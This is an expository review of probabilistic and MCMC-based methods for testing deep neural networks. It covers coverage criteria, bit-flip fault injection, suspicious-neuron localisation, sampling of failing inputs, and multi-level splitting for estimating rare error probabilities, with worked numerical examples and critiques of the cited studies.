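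In 2023, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues reported in *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks* that only two of 256 runs of the original method reached full coverage on larger networks for clothing pictures and CIFAR-10. Final coverage was typically about 87%, and they worried that the missing 13% might include the most important features. Their version weights each feature by how much perturbing it changes the Bayesian network's probabilities, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The search then targets the intervals with the highest weights first.

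Alshareef and colleagues give full figures for one setting on the clothing network, with nine features of seven intervals each. The unweighted search raised coverage from 81.0% to 84.1% (from 51 to 53 of the 63 intervals) and found one error. The weighted search reached three new intervals, raised its own score from 84.1% to 89.6%, and found three errors. They conclude that weighting achieves higher coverage, but the two scores aren't on the same scale. A search that starts with the most heavily weighted intervals will almost inevitably raise the weighted score, and the difference between one error and three is too small to show much.

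### Bit flips in stored weights

Stray radiation or an electrical disturbance can flip a bit in a computer's memory and so change one of a network's weights. *Towards a Bayesian Approach for Assessing Fault Tolerance of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Cyriac and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to study such faults called Bayesian Deep Learning based Fault Injection (BDLFI). The method keeps the inputs fixed and treats the bit flips as random. Each weight occupies 32 bits, and whether each bit flips is an independent Bernoulli (yes-or-no) variable with probability p. BDLFI flips the chosen bits and uses MCMC to infer the distribution of the network's classification error for a given p.

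A hypothetical network has a single weight of 0.75 and answers "yes" if the weight times the input x exceeds 0.6. The correct answer is "yes" for both x = 2 and x = 1. The standard 32-bit format stores a number as a sign, an eight-bit exponent that sets its scale, and a 23-bit fraction.

| Flipped bit | New weight | Answer for x = 2 | Answer for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 | no | no |
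| Highest exponent bit | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ | yes | yes |
| One of the next six exponent bits | at most 0.19 | no | no |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.5 | yes | no |
| One of the other 22 fraction bits | above 0.75, up to 0.875 | yes | yes |

Seven of the 32 possible flips change the answer for x = 2, and eight change it for x = 1, which lies closer to the cut-off. If p is 0.001, the chance of a wrong answer is about 0.7% for x = 2 and 0.8% for x = 1.

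Banerjee and colleagues found the same tendency in a small network, where faults most often caused errors near the boundary between classes. In both this network and ResNet-18, which they tested on CIFAR-10, the average error hardly changed while p was small, then rose steeply. Contrary to earlier work, they found no direct relationship between a fault's layer and the resulting error. They describe these results as preliminary.

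This calculation may not need MCMC. The probability of each flip is known and the flips are independent, so one can draw them directly and get independent samples of the network's error. A Markov chain would be more useful for sampling only the flips that cause a misclassification, which may be rare and follow no simple formula.

Banerjee and colleagues also treat the chain's mixing as a measure of "completeness", meaning that further injections no longer change the result. This is reasonable for an average error rate, but as with Themis, a stable average doesn't show that the chain has sampled every rare and damaging combination.

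BDLFI finds damaging hardware faults rather than inputs that make the network err. In the example, the network's outputs for both inputs are correct as long as its memory is intact. An engineer could protect the sign and exponent bits, but the trained network has no mistake to correct.

### Cheaper probabilistic coverage

Two coverage criteria from 2025 use probability models that need no sampling. In *K-SNAC*, Woo, Shin and colleagues tried to fix strong neuron activation coverage, which counts a neuron as covered if some test raises its value above the highest value in the training data. A single unusual training image can set that threshold. If 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images come from the same source, a neuron's highest value across both sets has only a one-in-seven chance of being in the test set. The score therefore depends heavily on test set size, with a correlation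 of 0.97 in their experiments.

K-SNAC replaces the maximum with a neuron's mean value on the training data plus k standard deviations. The random quantity is the neuron's value on a training image, before the activation function. If these values are normally distributed, k = 1.645 marks off the top 5% and k = 2.326 the top 1%. For a neuron with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the thresholds are 2.82 and 3.16. The overhead is small because the program keeps only two running totals per neuron, the sum of the values and the sum of their squares.

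The new score's correlations with test set size are only 0.14 and 0.20. Woo and colleagues present this as a sign of stability, but the thresholds may instead be too easy to pass. Their smallest test sets have 1,000 images. If each image has a 1% chance of pushing a neuron's activation past its threshold, the chance that none of them does is 0.004%. Under the paper's assumption, nearly every neuron should therefore count as covered in every test set, and most of the variation in the score must come from neurons that don't fit the assumption.

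Woo and colleagues also report correlations between −0.58 and −0.75 between coverage and CLEVER scores, which estimate how large a change is needed to fool a network. A higher CLEVER score normally means a more robust network, so the negative correlations suggest that higher coverage goes with lower robustness, but Woo and colleagues interpret them as showing the opposite. They acknowledge that the normal distribution is only an approximation and that they haven't shown that K-SNAC finds more faults.

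Shi, Yin and Shi (2025), in *Markov model based coverage testing of deep learning software systems*, use Markov chains as the model, not as a way of sampling. They identify the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions and use them to build two matrices of transition probabilities, one from the training data and one from the test data. The coverage score comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two matrices, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

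In a simplified example, one state leads to two others with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the training data but 0.5 and 0.5 in the test data. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It would be zero if the test data followed the training probabilities, so less familiar behaviour scores higher. Shi and colleagues report that higher scores were associated with more detected faults.

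### DeepFault: counting passes and failures

Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, try to identify the neurons behind a network's errors without a probability model. They borrow a technique for finding faulty lines in ordinary programs, which looks for lines that run often in failed tests and seldom in successful ones. For each neuron, DeepFault counts how often it was active and inactive when the network was right and when it was wrong. It then turns the four counts into a "suspiciousness" score, using one of three formulas:

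- Tarantula = (share of failures with the neuron active) / (that share + share of passes with the neuron active)
- Ochiai = (failures with the neuron active) / √(all failures × all inputs with the neuron active)
- D* = (failures with the neuron active)³ / (passes with the neuron active + failures with it inactive)

Suppose a network gets 90 images right and 10 wrong. Neuron X is active for 18 of the passes and 8 of the failures, and neuron Y for none of the passes and 2 of the failures. Tarantula gives X a score of 0.8 and Y the maximum of 1. Ochiai scores X slightly higher than Y, at 0.50 against 0.45, and D* scores X much higher, at 25.6 against 1.

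Tarantula ranks Y first based on only two images, and a posterior would show how weak that evidence is. If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, then after two failures out of two, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate for inputs that activate Y is between 29% and 99%. This posterior also has an exact formula, so adding it to DeepFault wouldn't require MCMC either.

DeepFault makes new tests by changing the pixels of correctly classified images in the direction that most increases the suspicious neurons' average activation. No pixel may change by more than 10% of its range. Eniser and colleagues compared this with the same procedure applied to randomly chosen neurons. The Themis experiments had no such control. These are the network's accuracies on the new images in three of Eniser and colleagues' tests.

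| Network and number of neurons | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit network, 1 neuron | 26% | 16% | 20% | 59% |
| Third digit network, 10 neurons | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| First CIFAR-10 network, 10 neurons | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |

Choosing suspicious neurons clearly helps with digits, and Tarantula and Ochiai also help on this CIFAR-10 network, although D* does no better than chance. But exciting one random neuron made the first digit network misclassify 41% of the images. Some of the success of any method that uses gradients to excite neurons, including Themis, may therefore depend little on which neurons it targets.

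Eniser and colleagues conclude that the suspicious neurons have badly trained weights, but the neurons could also be working properly. DeepFault analyses each class separately, so a neuron that is active mainly when the network misclassifies a 7 may just detect 1s. Exciting it would then push the network towards classifying a 7 as a 1. Making one image took a second on average for the digit networks and 24.3 seconds for the CIFAR-10 networks.

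*White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presents SUNTest, a later tool that combines suspicious neurons with Metropolis–Hastings. It uses the chain only to choose the next mutation, such as a blur or a rotation. SUNTest ranks ten mutations by how often they have revealed new types of fault and raised the search objective. It always accepts a move to a higher-ranked mutation, and accepts a move d places down with probability 0.9ᵈ, which is 73% for three places. If the ranking stayed fixed and every proposal were equally likely, the top mutation would be used about 15% of the time and the bottom one 6%. The ranking changes during the search, so the chain has no fixed target distribution and provides no inference about the neurons. Guo and colleagues report that SUNTest found up to 80.9 more types of fault than existing generators.

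### What a joint model adds

Unlike separate distributions for two features, a joint table has an entry for each combination of their intervals, and the search can target empty entries. This works only if the features preserve the relevant behaviour. Principal component analysis keeps the combinations of neurons that vary most, but a rare error may depend on a combination that hardly varies.

The tables also grow quickly. With three features per layer and five intervals per feature, the table for one feature in the next layer has 5⁴ = 625 entries. With five features and seven intervals, it has 7⁶ = 117,649. Each test can fill only one entry per table, so filling the larger table would take more than 100,000 inputs even if every test filled a new entry. Berthier and colleagues acknowledge that their method is practical only with few features and few intervals, so it treats many different activations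 as the same.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, avoid such tables by measuring the distribution of a whole layer's outputs. They report that their score rises with the diversity of a test set and that using it to guide mutations exposes more varied errors. But even a basic description of how a layer's neurons vary together can be large. For 1,000 neurons, it takes 500,500 numbers to record how each neuron varies and how each pair varies together, and these still don't describe combinations of three or more.

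Gupta, Saha and Rai (2024), in *Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage*, object that existing criteria measure each neuron or layer in isolation, and they base their own on the network's outputs. The class scores combine the effects of all the neurons, so a tester gets some joint information without modelling the network's internals. *DeepGini* also uses these scores. However, an input that the network confidently misclassifies can have much the same scores as one it classifies correctly.

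## Can the Markov chain search through the inputs themselves?

Themis runs its Markov chains on the mean and spread of a neuron's responses, so the chains never produce test inputs. A chain can also search the inputs directly. Each state is then an input, such as an image or a sequence of wind gusts, and the computer has to run the system under test on every proposed state. If the chain's target distribution favours inputs on which the network errs, the states the chain visits become a collection of such inputs.

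### The distribution of failing inputs

Let p(x) be the probability density of the inputs that the network will meet in use, and let e(x) be 1 if the network errs on x and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of inputs on which the network errs:

p(x | error) = p(x) e(x) / μ.

Here μ is the overall probability of an error. This distribution contains only failing inputs, in the proportions users would encounter them. The value of μ is unknown, but it cancels in the acceptance ratio. Estimating μ requires other methods.

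Suppose a network classifies a single number x, and the right answer is always "normal". The network answers "alarm" when x is above 3 or below −3. In use, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the network errs on 0.27% of inputs. A tester could draw random inputs and keep the ones that cause errors, which gives independent draws from p(x | error) but takes about 370 tests per error.

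A Markov chain is hard to start on this target. The density is zero at both x = 0 and a proposed x = 0.5, so the acceptance ratio is 0/0. A program could accept all such moves, but the chain would then move at random until it reached an error by chance.

One remedy is to replace the error term e(x) with exp(−d(x)²/(2σ²)), where d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest failing value, so that near misses also get some weight. The new term equals 1 for a failing input and shrinks with distance, faster if σ is small. These are some possible moves with σ = 0.5.

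| Error term | Current x | Proposed x | Acceptance ratio | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | 0.5 | 0/0 | – | undefined |
| Hard | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.26 | 0.14 | moves to 3.6 |
| Hard | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.55 | stays at 3.6 |
| Hard | 3.6 | 3.1 | 5.3 | – | moves to 3.1 |
| Softened | 0 | 0.5 | 216 | – | moves to 0.5 |
| Softened | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.30 | 0.12 | moves to 3.1 |

The softened chain moves quickly from 0 towards the errors, but it also spends time just short of them. With σ = 0.5, the target peaks at 2.4 and −2.4, where the network is right, and only 11% of the draws are errors. With σ = 0.1, 65% are. The tester can discard the draws that are not errors, and the rest follow p(x | error) exactly, because the softened term is 1 for every failing input.

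The distance d isn't available for a real network, so the tester needs a measurable quantity that shrinks as an error gets closer, such as the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class.

The other remedy is to keep the hard term and start the chain at a known error. Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, find that first error by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. In one example, a simulated drone should hover at the centre of a square while random disturbances push it about. Because of a sign error, the controller makes no correction in narrow diagonal corridors. About 10,000 learning runs and 10 million runs of the chain produced many flights that left the square. In an equally large number of purely random flights, none did. The controller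 is a few lines of ordinary code, so the example doesn't show how well the method works on a neural network.

### An earlier version for ordinary programs

Testers of ordinary software used Markov chains to generate inputs before anyone applied coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. They started from the observation that failing inputs cluster. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) reports that several studies have independently found that the neighbours of a failing input usually fail too, and those of a passing input usually pass. Adaptive random testing uses this pattern by choosing new tests as far as possible from those that passed.

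Zhou, Okamura and Dohi (2013), in *Enhancing Performance of Random Testing through Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods*, treat the search for failing inputs as a Bayesian estimation problem and use MCMC to generate the tests. Unlike adaptive random testing, their method can use what the tester already knows about the program.

A small invented example shows how such an estimate can guide a search. A program accepts whole numbers from 0 to 99 and fails on one block of ten consecutive numbers. The block is equally likely to start anywhere from 0 to 90, which gives 91 possibilities. If the program passes on 50, the block can't start between 41 and 50, and 81 possibilities remain. Ten of them include 20, so the program now has a 12.3% chance of failing on 20. Only two include 52, so the chance of failing on 52 drops from 11.0% to 2.5%. A chain that targets these probabilities would propose 20 as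 the next test five times as often as 52.

The target in this example describes the tester's beliefs, so it changes after every test, and the search can begin before anyone has found an error. If the target is p(x | error) instead, it stays fixed, and the chain has to find the inputs that cause errors.

Zhou and colleagues compared their generator with ordinary and adaptive random testing on real programs and concluded that it may "drastically improve" testing. *Application of Markov Chain Monte Carlo Random Testing to Test Case Prioritization* (Zhou, Okamura and Dohi, 2012) used the same scheme to decide which existing tests to rerun first after a program changes. On this task, it performed about as well as adaptive random methods and took much less time.

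The clustering of errors is less helpful with images, because a passing test on a 28 × 28 digit rules out very little of a 784-dimensional space. But a neural network's class scores provide more information than a pass or a failure, since they show how close the network came to a different answer.

### Sampling images with a chosen confidence

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, use those scores to guide the chain. The tester chooses a class and a confidence, for example "sphere, 100%", and the method samples images to which the network gives roughly that confidence. Almost no image gives exactly the chosen value, so they soften the target with a hierarchical model, in which each random quantity depends on the one before it:

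1. Draw a short list of numbers z from a simple distribution p(z).
2. Turn it into an image x = g(z).
3. Run the network to get its confidence f(x) in the chosen class.
4. Draw u from a normal distribution with mean f(x) and standard deviation σ.

The chain then samples z given that u equals the chosen confidence. For a confidence of 1, its target is proportional to

p(z) × exp(−(1 − f(g(z)))² / (2σ²)).

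Booth and colleagues set σ to 0.05. The second factor is then 0.61 for a confidence of 0.95, 0.14 for 0.90 and about 2 × 10⁻²² for 0.50. The chain would accept a move from an image with confidence 0.95 to an equally probable image with confidence 0.90 about 22% of the time.

The softening helps less when the network assigns very high confidence to another class. Doubling the confidence from 0.0001 to 0.0002 raises the second factor by only 4%, so the chain again has little to guide it. A target based on the logarithm of the confidence would have a clearer slope there.

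The generator g defines which images count as realistic. For CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, z describes the objects in the scene and g draws them. Booth and colleagues wrote the distribution of scenes by hand. For MNIST digits and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, they trained generative networks that turn random numbers into images. In the digit networks, z has only five numbers.

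A classifier can be confident and correct, so Booth and colleagues find errors by leaving the chosen class out of the input distribution. For instance, they train a generator on every digit except 8, then sample images that the classifier confidently classifies as an 8. If the generator never produces 8s, every such image is an error, and nobody has to label it.

For the ten digits, the network's average confidence in the missing class was between 0.953 and 0.990 on the sampled images. For nine of the ten clothing classes, the average was between 0.886 and 0.971, and the sampler failed for the tenth, trousers. The CLEVR results were more mixed, with averages of 0.972 for one cylinder, 0.929 for one cube, 0.843 for one sphere and 0.545 for two cylinders.

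One CLEVR scene contained only cylinders and cubes, but the classifier was 97.1% confident that it contained one sphere. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect an output, marked a small red cylinder. When Booth and colleagues removed that cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%. An engineer can act on an error like this because it links a wrong answer to a particular object.

Looking through a test set takes less computation than sampling, but it may turn up few confident errors. The 15,000 CLEVR test images contained no scene that the classifier confidently misread as having two cylinders, while the sampler produced some. Among 10,000 test digits, the classifier confidently disagreed with the label on 84. Booth and colleagues checked these by hand and found that 60 of the labels were wrong, so the classifier was wrong on only 24.

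### What the high confidences leave open

The average confidences show that most draws met the request, but not how varied the draws were. A chain that found one misread 6 and then made only tiny changes to it could also average 0.98. Booth and colleagues leave it to future work to estimate how much of the target the samples cover.

Failed searches are hard to interpret too. The clothing generator may never produce an image that the classifier labels as trousers, or the chain may have missed such images. Booth and colleagues faced the same question when they searched for digits that the classifier scored as ambiguous between two classes. With a generator that produces sharp images, they rarely found any. To test the sampler, they trained a classifier to split its confidence evenly between a digit's true class and the next one up. The chain then found ambiguous images for all ten such pairs,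 so they concluded that the original classifier seldom gives ambiguous predictions for sharp images.

That conclusion may be right, but the test was easy. The modified classifier was trained to be unsure about every image, so roughly one random image in ten would already have met each request. A harder test would be to plant an error that affects one image in 10,000 and check whether the chain finds it.

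A flawed generator can also produce false errors. If a generator trained without 8s sometimes draws a shape that people would read as an 8, the classifier is right to call it one, but the method counts this as an error. The chain makes this worse because it searches for those shapes. Booth and colleagues show sample images, many of them plausible mistakes such as thin 8s classified as 1s, but they don't report how many of the sampled digits a person would call errors. CLEVR avoids the problem because the scene description lists the objects. The chain also can't find errors on a style of handwriting that the generator never produces.

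Another of their experiments relied on a small sample of dependent draws. They compared two digit classifiers trained on photographs of house numbers, one of which had also been adapted to handwriting using unlabelled digits. The adapted classifier was more accurate overall, at 71% against 61%. But on 100 confidently classified images sampled for each classifier and labelled by hand, it was less accurate, at 72% against 80%. Even if the images had been independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 12 points, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

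The running time depends mostly on the generator. On one graphics processor, a step took 1.18 seconds for digits and 3.75 seconds for CLEVR. Booth and colleagues stopped after 2,000 draws for digits and 500 for CLEVR, or about 39 and 31 minutes per request. They chose these limits based on the results and the computing budget. At the CLEVR speed, a chain as long as Lipkis and Agogino's would take more than a year.

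### What gradients add

Random steps become less useful as the number of dimensions grows. If an error requires 50 small disturbances to line up in a particular way, a random step through those 50 dimensions typically moves only about 14% of its length (1/√50) in the useful direction. The gradient of the target gives that direction.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the current state as a ball on a landscape whose valleys are the probable regions. It gives the ball a random push, uses the gradient to compute the ball's path over many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point. Because the ball can travel far and still end somewhere probable, the chain can make large moves without rejecting most of them. Booth and colleagues used this method for digits and clothing, but they had to use random steps for CLEVR because their drawing program doesn't provide gradients.

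In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) apply Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to systems that act over time. Each state of their chain is a whole sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise. They soften the error term with a normal distribution over the distance to failure, for example how close a car came to a pedestrian. They compute gradients through the entire simulation, including any neural network in it.

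Their first test system is a small neural network that balances a pendulum for five seconds while random torques disturb it 50 times. The second is a car with a conventional controller approaching a pedestrian. In the third, a neural network lands a spacecraft using noisy instruments. They compare the method with plain random testing and with particle Gibbs, an MCMC method that needs no gradients. Coverage here measures how close the discovered failures are to the points of a grid over the possible disturbances, and its maximum is 1.

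| System | Method | Draws that fail | Failures per second | Coverage | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Hamiltonian | 98% | 8.0 | 0.75 | 22 |
| Pendulum | Particle Gibbs | 0.02% | 0.0011 | 0.0002 | 27 |
| Pendulum | Random | 0.3% | 1.2 | 0.024 | 2 |
| Car | Hamiltonian | 78% | 7.8 | 0.020 | 40 |
| Car | Particle Gibbs | 17% | 0.0065 | 0.00001 | 40 |
| Car | Random | 0.05% | 0.85 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 |
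| Lander | Hamiltonian | 16% | 0.41 | 0.21 | 375 |
| Lander | Particle Gibbs | 0.024% | 0.00003 | 0.003 | 810 |
| Lander | Random | 0.003% | 0.17 | 0.00002 | 13 |

Delecki and colleagues say that their method finds failures 5 to 10 times faster than the baselines. Based on the listed rates, the speedup over random testing is 6.7 times for the pendulum, 9.2 times for the car and 2.4 times for the lander. The speedup over particle Gibbs is more than 1,000 times for all three.

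The columns are not quite consistent, however. Each method drew 10,000 samples for the pendulum, so random testing should have found about 30 failures in two minutes. That is 0.25 failures per second, a fifth of the listed rate. At that rate, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would find failures about 30 times as fast as random testing.

Both factors overstate the gain because they count the chain's dependent draws as independent. Delecki and colleagues don't report an effective sample size, and if 30 successive draws carried only as much information as one independent draw, even the larger advantage would disappear. The coverage scores are some evidence that the failures were varied, but they compare about 9,800 failures from the chains with about 30 from random testing, and more failures usually cover more of the grid.

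### Chains stuck in one error region

In the one-dimensional example, half the errors are above 3 and half are below −3. A chain at 3.2 with normally distributed steps of standard deviation 0.5 would need a jump of more than 12 standard deviations to cross the gap, so anyone relying on its samples would wrongly conclude that all errors involve large positive numbers. Softening the error term with σ = 0.5 connects the two regions, but the target density at x = 0 is still about 1.8 million times lower than at its peaks.

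Standard MCMC methods are notorious for mixing poorly between separate peaks, even in low dimensions, according to the review *MCMC for multi-modal distributions* (2025). In *PriorGuide* (2025), a chain often became trapped in one half of a test problem whose solutions form two crescents. Gradients don't solve the problem, because they tend to lead the chain to a nearby peak, which may be the one it has already explored (*Diffusion-based supervised learning of generative models for efficient sampling of multimodal distributions*).

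Delecki and colleagues run 10 chains for the pendulum, 20 for the car and 30 for the lander, each from a different starting point. For the lander, they choose the starting points with a separate optimizer. Several chains can find several error regions, but the share of draws in each region depends on where the chains started. If the second error region in the example began at −3.5 instead of −3, it would contain 15% of the errors. But if five of ten chains started on each side and stayed there, half of the draws would come from that region.

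Something like this may have happened with the pendulum. Random testing draws from the true distribution of failures, and its failures had an average log-likelihood of −18.4. Those found by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo averaged −24.7, so they were much less likely on average. The pendulum can fall either way, and the falls that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampled averaged −17.4 in one direction and −28.1 in the other. Its overall average fits if about two thirds of these falls were in the less likely direction, compared with perhaps a tenth in random testing. This difference hardly matters to an engineer who wants a list of ways to fail, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding which failure to fix first.

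Tempering is a more systematic remedy. It raises the error term to a power λ that grows from 0 to 1, so the chains first explore ordinary inputs and gradually concentrate on errors. In the softened example, the target at x = 0 is about 60% of its peak when λ is 0.1, and chains cross easily. When λ reaches 1, the chains are separated again, so tempering helps mainly by spreading them out beforehand.

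Starting points can affect the samples even in very long runs. Lipkis and Agogino still saw unevenness from the learning stage in their drone samples, though it faded as the chain continued.

Some researchers search without a Markov chain. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes FAMIS, which trains several normalizing flows, neural networks that turn simple random numbers into samples with a known density. A repulsion term pushes the flows apart so that they cover different failure regions, and an additional broad distribution continues to sample elsewhere. FAMIS doesn't need an initial set of failures. Its main purpose is to estimate the probability of failure, but its samples also show where the failures are.

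### Predicting failures and repairing them

Once a tester has a sample of failures, an engineer can change the system to prevent them, but the new design may fail in other ways. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, therefore alternate between sampling failures and sampling designs. Their target for the external conditions y, given a design x, is proportional to

p(y) × exp(J(x, y)),

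where J is a cost that measures how badly the system performs. For designs, the sign changes: the target favours those with a low average cost across the current set of failures. Each round updates a population of designs and then a population of failures for the best design.

Strictly speaking, this target has no error term. Ordinary conditions with zero cost stay in it, and if they are 1,000 times as probable as a failure with a cost of 5, the chain visits them about seven times as often as that failure. The units of J also matter, because measuring the same cost in cents instead of dollars multiplies J by 100 and makes the chain concentrate on the very worst cases. The tester therefore sets the balance between likely and severe conditions in the samples, perhaps without noticing.

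Dawson and Fan use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which moves a short way along the gradient, adds random noise, and accepts or rejects the result. They also run a version that takes only random steps. Their test problems include drones that must stay in radio contact in an uncertain wind described by 1,280 numbers, and a power grid with up to 80 transmission lines that can fail.

The baselines were gradient descent, which uses no random sampling and alternates between finding worse conditions and improving the design, and domain randomization, which optimizes the design against randomly drawn conditions. Dawson and Fan then tested each final design on 100,000 random conditions. On the drone and power grid problems, both baselines appeared to have repaired all the predicted failures, but the random conditions revealed many more. The sampled failures accurately predicted the worst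 cases. On a third problem, in which robots search for other robots that are hiding, gradient descent also found useful failures.

Using gradients instead of random steps cut the number of rounds the sampler needed by up to half, but each round took two to three times as long, so this saved no time. The better reason to use gradients is that the final designs had up to ten times lower cost.

Dawson and Fan also prove that the number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. The proof assumes that the prior curves more sharply than the cost outside some ball of radius R. If that holds everywhere, the target has a single peak and no chain can get stuck. If it holds only outside the ball, the bound contains a factor of exp(40LR²), where L limits how sharply the cost can curve. With LR² = 1, that factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the theorem gives little assurance that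 sampling will be fast for a system with several separate ways to fail.

### Sampling compared with gradient attacks

Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Gradient attacks such as PGD are used for the first aim and can stop as soon as they find an error. A Markov chain is usually a slow way to find a single error.

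Optimization can also find the most likely failure, but that failure may not resemble most of the others. In the one-dimensional example, the most likely errors are just beyond 3 and −3, so an optimizer that starts above zero stops at about 3 every time. Yet 17% of the errors are above 3.5 or below −3.5, and a sampler would draw them in that proportion.

The difference grows with the number of dimensions. The highest probability density among the pendulum failures that Delecki and colleagues sampled was more than 10 million times that of a failure with the average log-likelihood. An engineer would still be far more likely to see a failure with a log-likelihood near the average, because there are so many more such failures.

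Attacks from many seeds produce more varied errors, but not in proportion to how often those errors would occur. An attack that succeeds on 1,000 seeds gives 1,000 errors, whether each would occur once a day or once in a billion years. Booth and colleagues add that most attacks insert fine patterns that natural images don't contain, while their sampler stays within the images its generator can produce. They compared their results with a test set rather than an attack, so Dawson and Fan's experiments are better evidence that sampling finds a wider range of failures than optimization does. Those experiments concern robots and power grids, though, and image classifiers may behave differently.

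Random testing with a good generator competes better when errors are only moderately rare. If a digit generator and classifier matched the 500 tests per second of Zhang and Sui's fuzzer, and one image in 1,000 were a confident error, random testing would find an independent error every two seconds on average. Booth and colleagues' chain took 1.18 seconds per draw, and its draws were dependent. If only one image in a million were an error, random testing would take more than half an hour per error, and a chain that mixed well could be much faster.

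## How is the probability of a rare error estimated?

A Markov chain that samples failing inputs doesn't measure how common they are, because the overall error probability μ cancels in its acceptance ratio. Someone deciding whether to release a network usually needs to know μ. Samples of an error that affects one image in a thousand can look like samples of an error that affects one in a billion, though users will encounter the first error a million times as often.

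### The error probability as an integral

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define μ using a trained network, a distribution p(x) of inputs and a property function s(x). The property function is a score that is zero or more when the network breaks the rule under test, and negative otherwise. For a classifier that puts the original image in class c, they use

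s(x) = (highest score of any other class on x) − (score of class c on x).

If s(x) is −2, class c leads by 2. If it is 0.5, another class has overtaken c and the prediction has changed. The error probability is then

μ = P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx,

where the bracketed term equals 1 for a failing input and 0 for any other. To study small changes to one image, Webb and colleagues make p(x) uniform over all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. In that case μ is the share of those images on which the prediction changes.

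The obvious way to estimate μ is to draw N random inputs and divide the number of errors by N. The relative error of this estimate (its standard deviation divided by μ) is √((1 − μ)/(μN)). If μ is one in a million, a million tests find one error on average, and the relative error is 100%. Reducing it to 10% takes 100 million tests, or 56 hours at 500 tests per second, which is roughly the speed of Zhang and Sui's fuzzer. If μ is one in a billion, reaching the same relative error at that speed would take more than six years.

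### Adaptive multi-level splitting

Multi-level splitting breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. It uses levels L₁ < L₂ < … that rise towards zero, and the identity

μ = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L₍K−1₎).

In the earlier example, a single number x follows a standard normal distribution, and errors occur above 3 and below −3. The score is s(x) = |x| − 3. The size of x exceeds 1.645 for 10% of inputs, and 2.576 for 10% of those. Of the inputs that pass both thresholds, 27% are errors. The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.0027, which is the correct probability of an error, and a modest sample is enough to estimate each factor.

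A tester doesn't know these cut-offs in advance, so the adaptive version of the method chooses them from the samples:

1. Draw N inputs from p(x) and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top fraction ρ of the inputs reach, or at zero if that score is already positive.
3. Multiply the running estimate of μ, which starts at 1, by the fraction of inputs at or above the new level.
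4. If the running estimate is now below a chosen threshold P_min, stop and return zero.
5. Discard the inputs below the level and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
6. Move each copy M times by Metropolis–Hastings, then go back to step 2 unless the level has reached zero.

Without step 6, the population would soon consist of copies of a few inputs. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the algorithm would choose its second level from only 100 distinct inputs, its third from about 10, and its fourth from one or two.

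The Markov chains in step 6 target p(x) restricted to inputs at or above the current level. They work like a chain restricted to failing inputs, but with the current level in place of the error boundary. If p(x) is uniform and the proposals are symmetric, the chain accepts every proposal that is an allowed image at or above the level. Webb and colleagues adjust the step size as the chains run, halving it when a chain accepts fewer than 23.4% of its proposals and raising it by 2% when it accepts more.

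The threshold P_min is their addition. If the network has no failing inputs at all, the standard algorithm creeps closer to zero forever.

### A one-in-a-million error

Suppose μ is one in a million, and the tester uses 1,000 inputs, a quantile of 0.1 and 100 moves. Each level contributes a factor of 0.1, so the algorithm needs six levels. Moving 1,000 inputs 100 times takes 100,000 runs of the network per level, or about 600,000 in total. (The last 100,000 only refresh the sample of failing inputs, so a tester who just wants μ can skip them.)

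If the inputs at every level were independent, each factor would have a squared relative error of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The six squared errors would add up to 0.054, and the square root of that sum gives a relative error of about 23% for the overall estimate. Plain sampling would need 18.5 million tests, 31 times as many, to be as accurate.

| Error probability | Levels | Network runs with splitting | Relative error | Plain tests for the same error |
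|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 300,000 | 16% | 37,000 |
| 1 in a million | 6 | 600,000 | 23% | 18.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | 9 | 900,000 | 28% | 12.3 billion |

Splitting is less efficient than plain Monte Carlo sampling for an error that affects one input in a thousand. The two are equally efficient somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and splitting's advantage grows quickly for rarer errors, because a tenfold drop in μ adds only one level.

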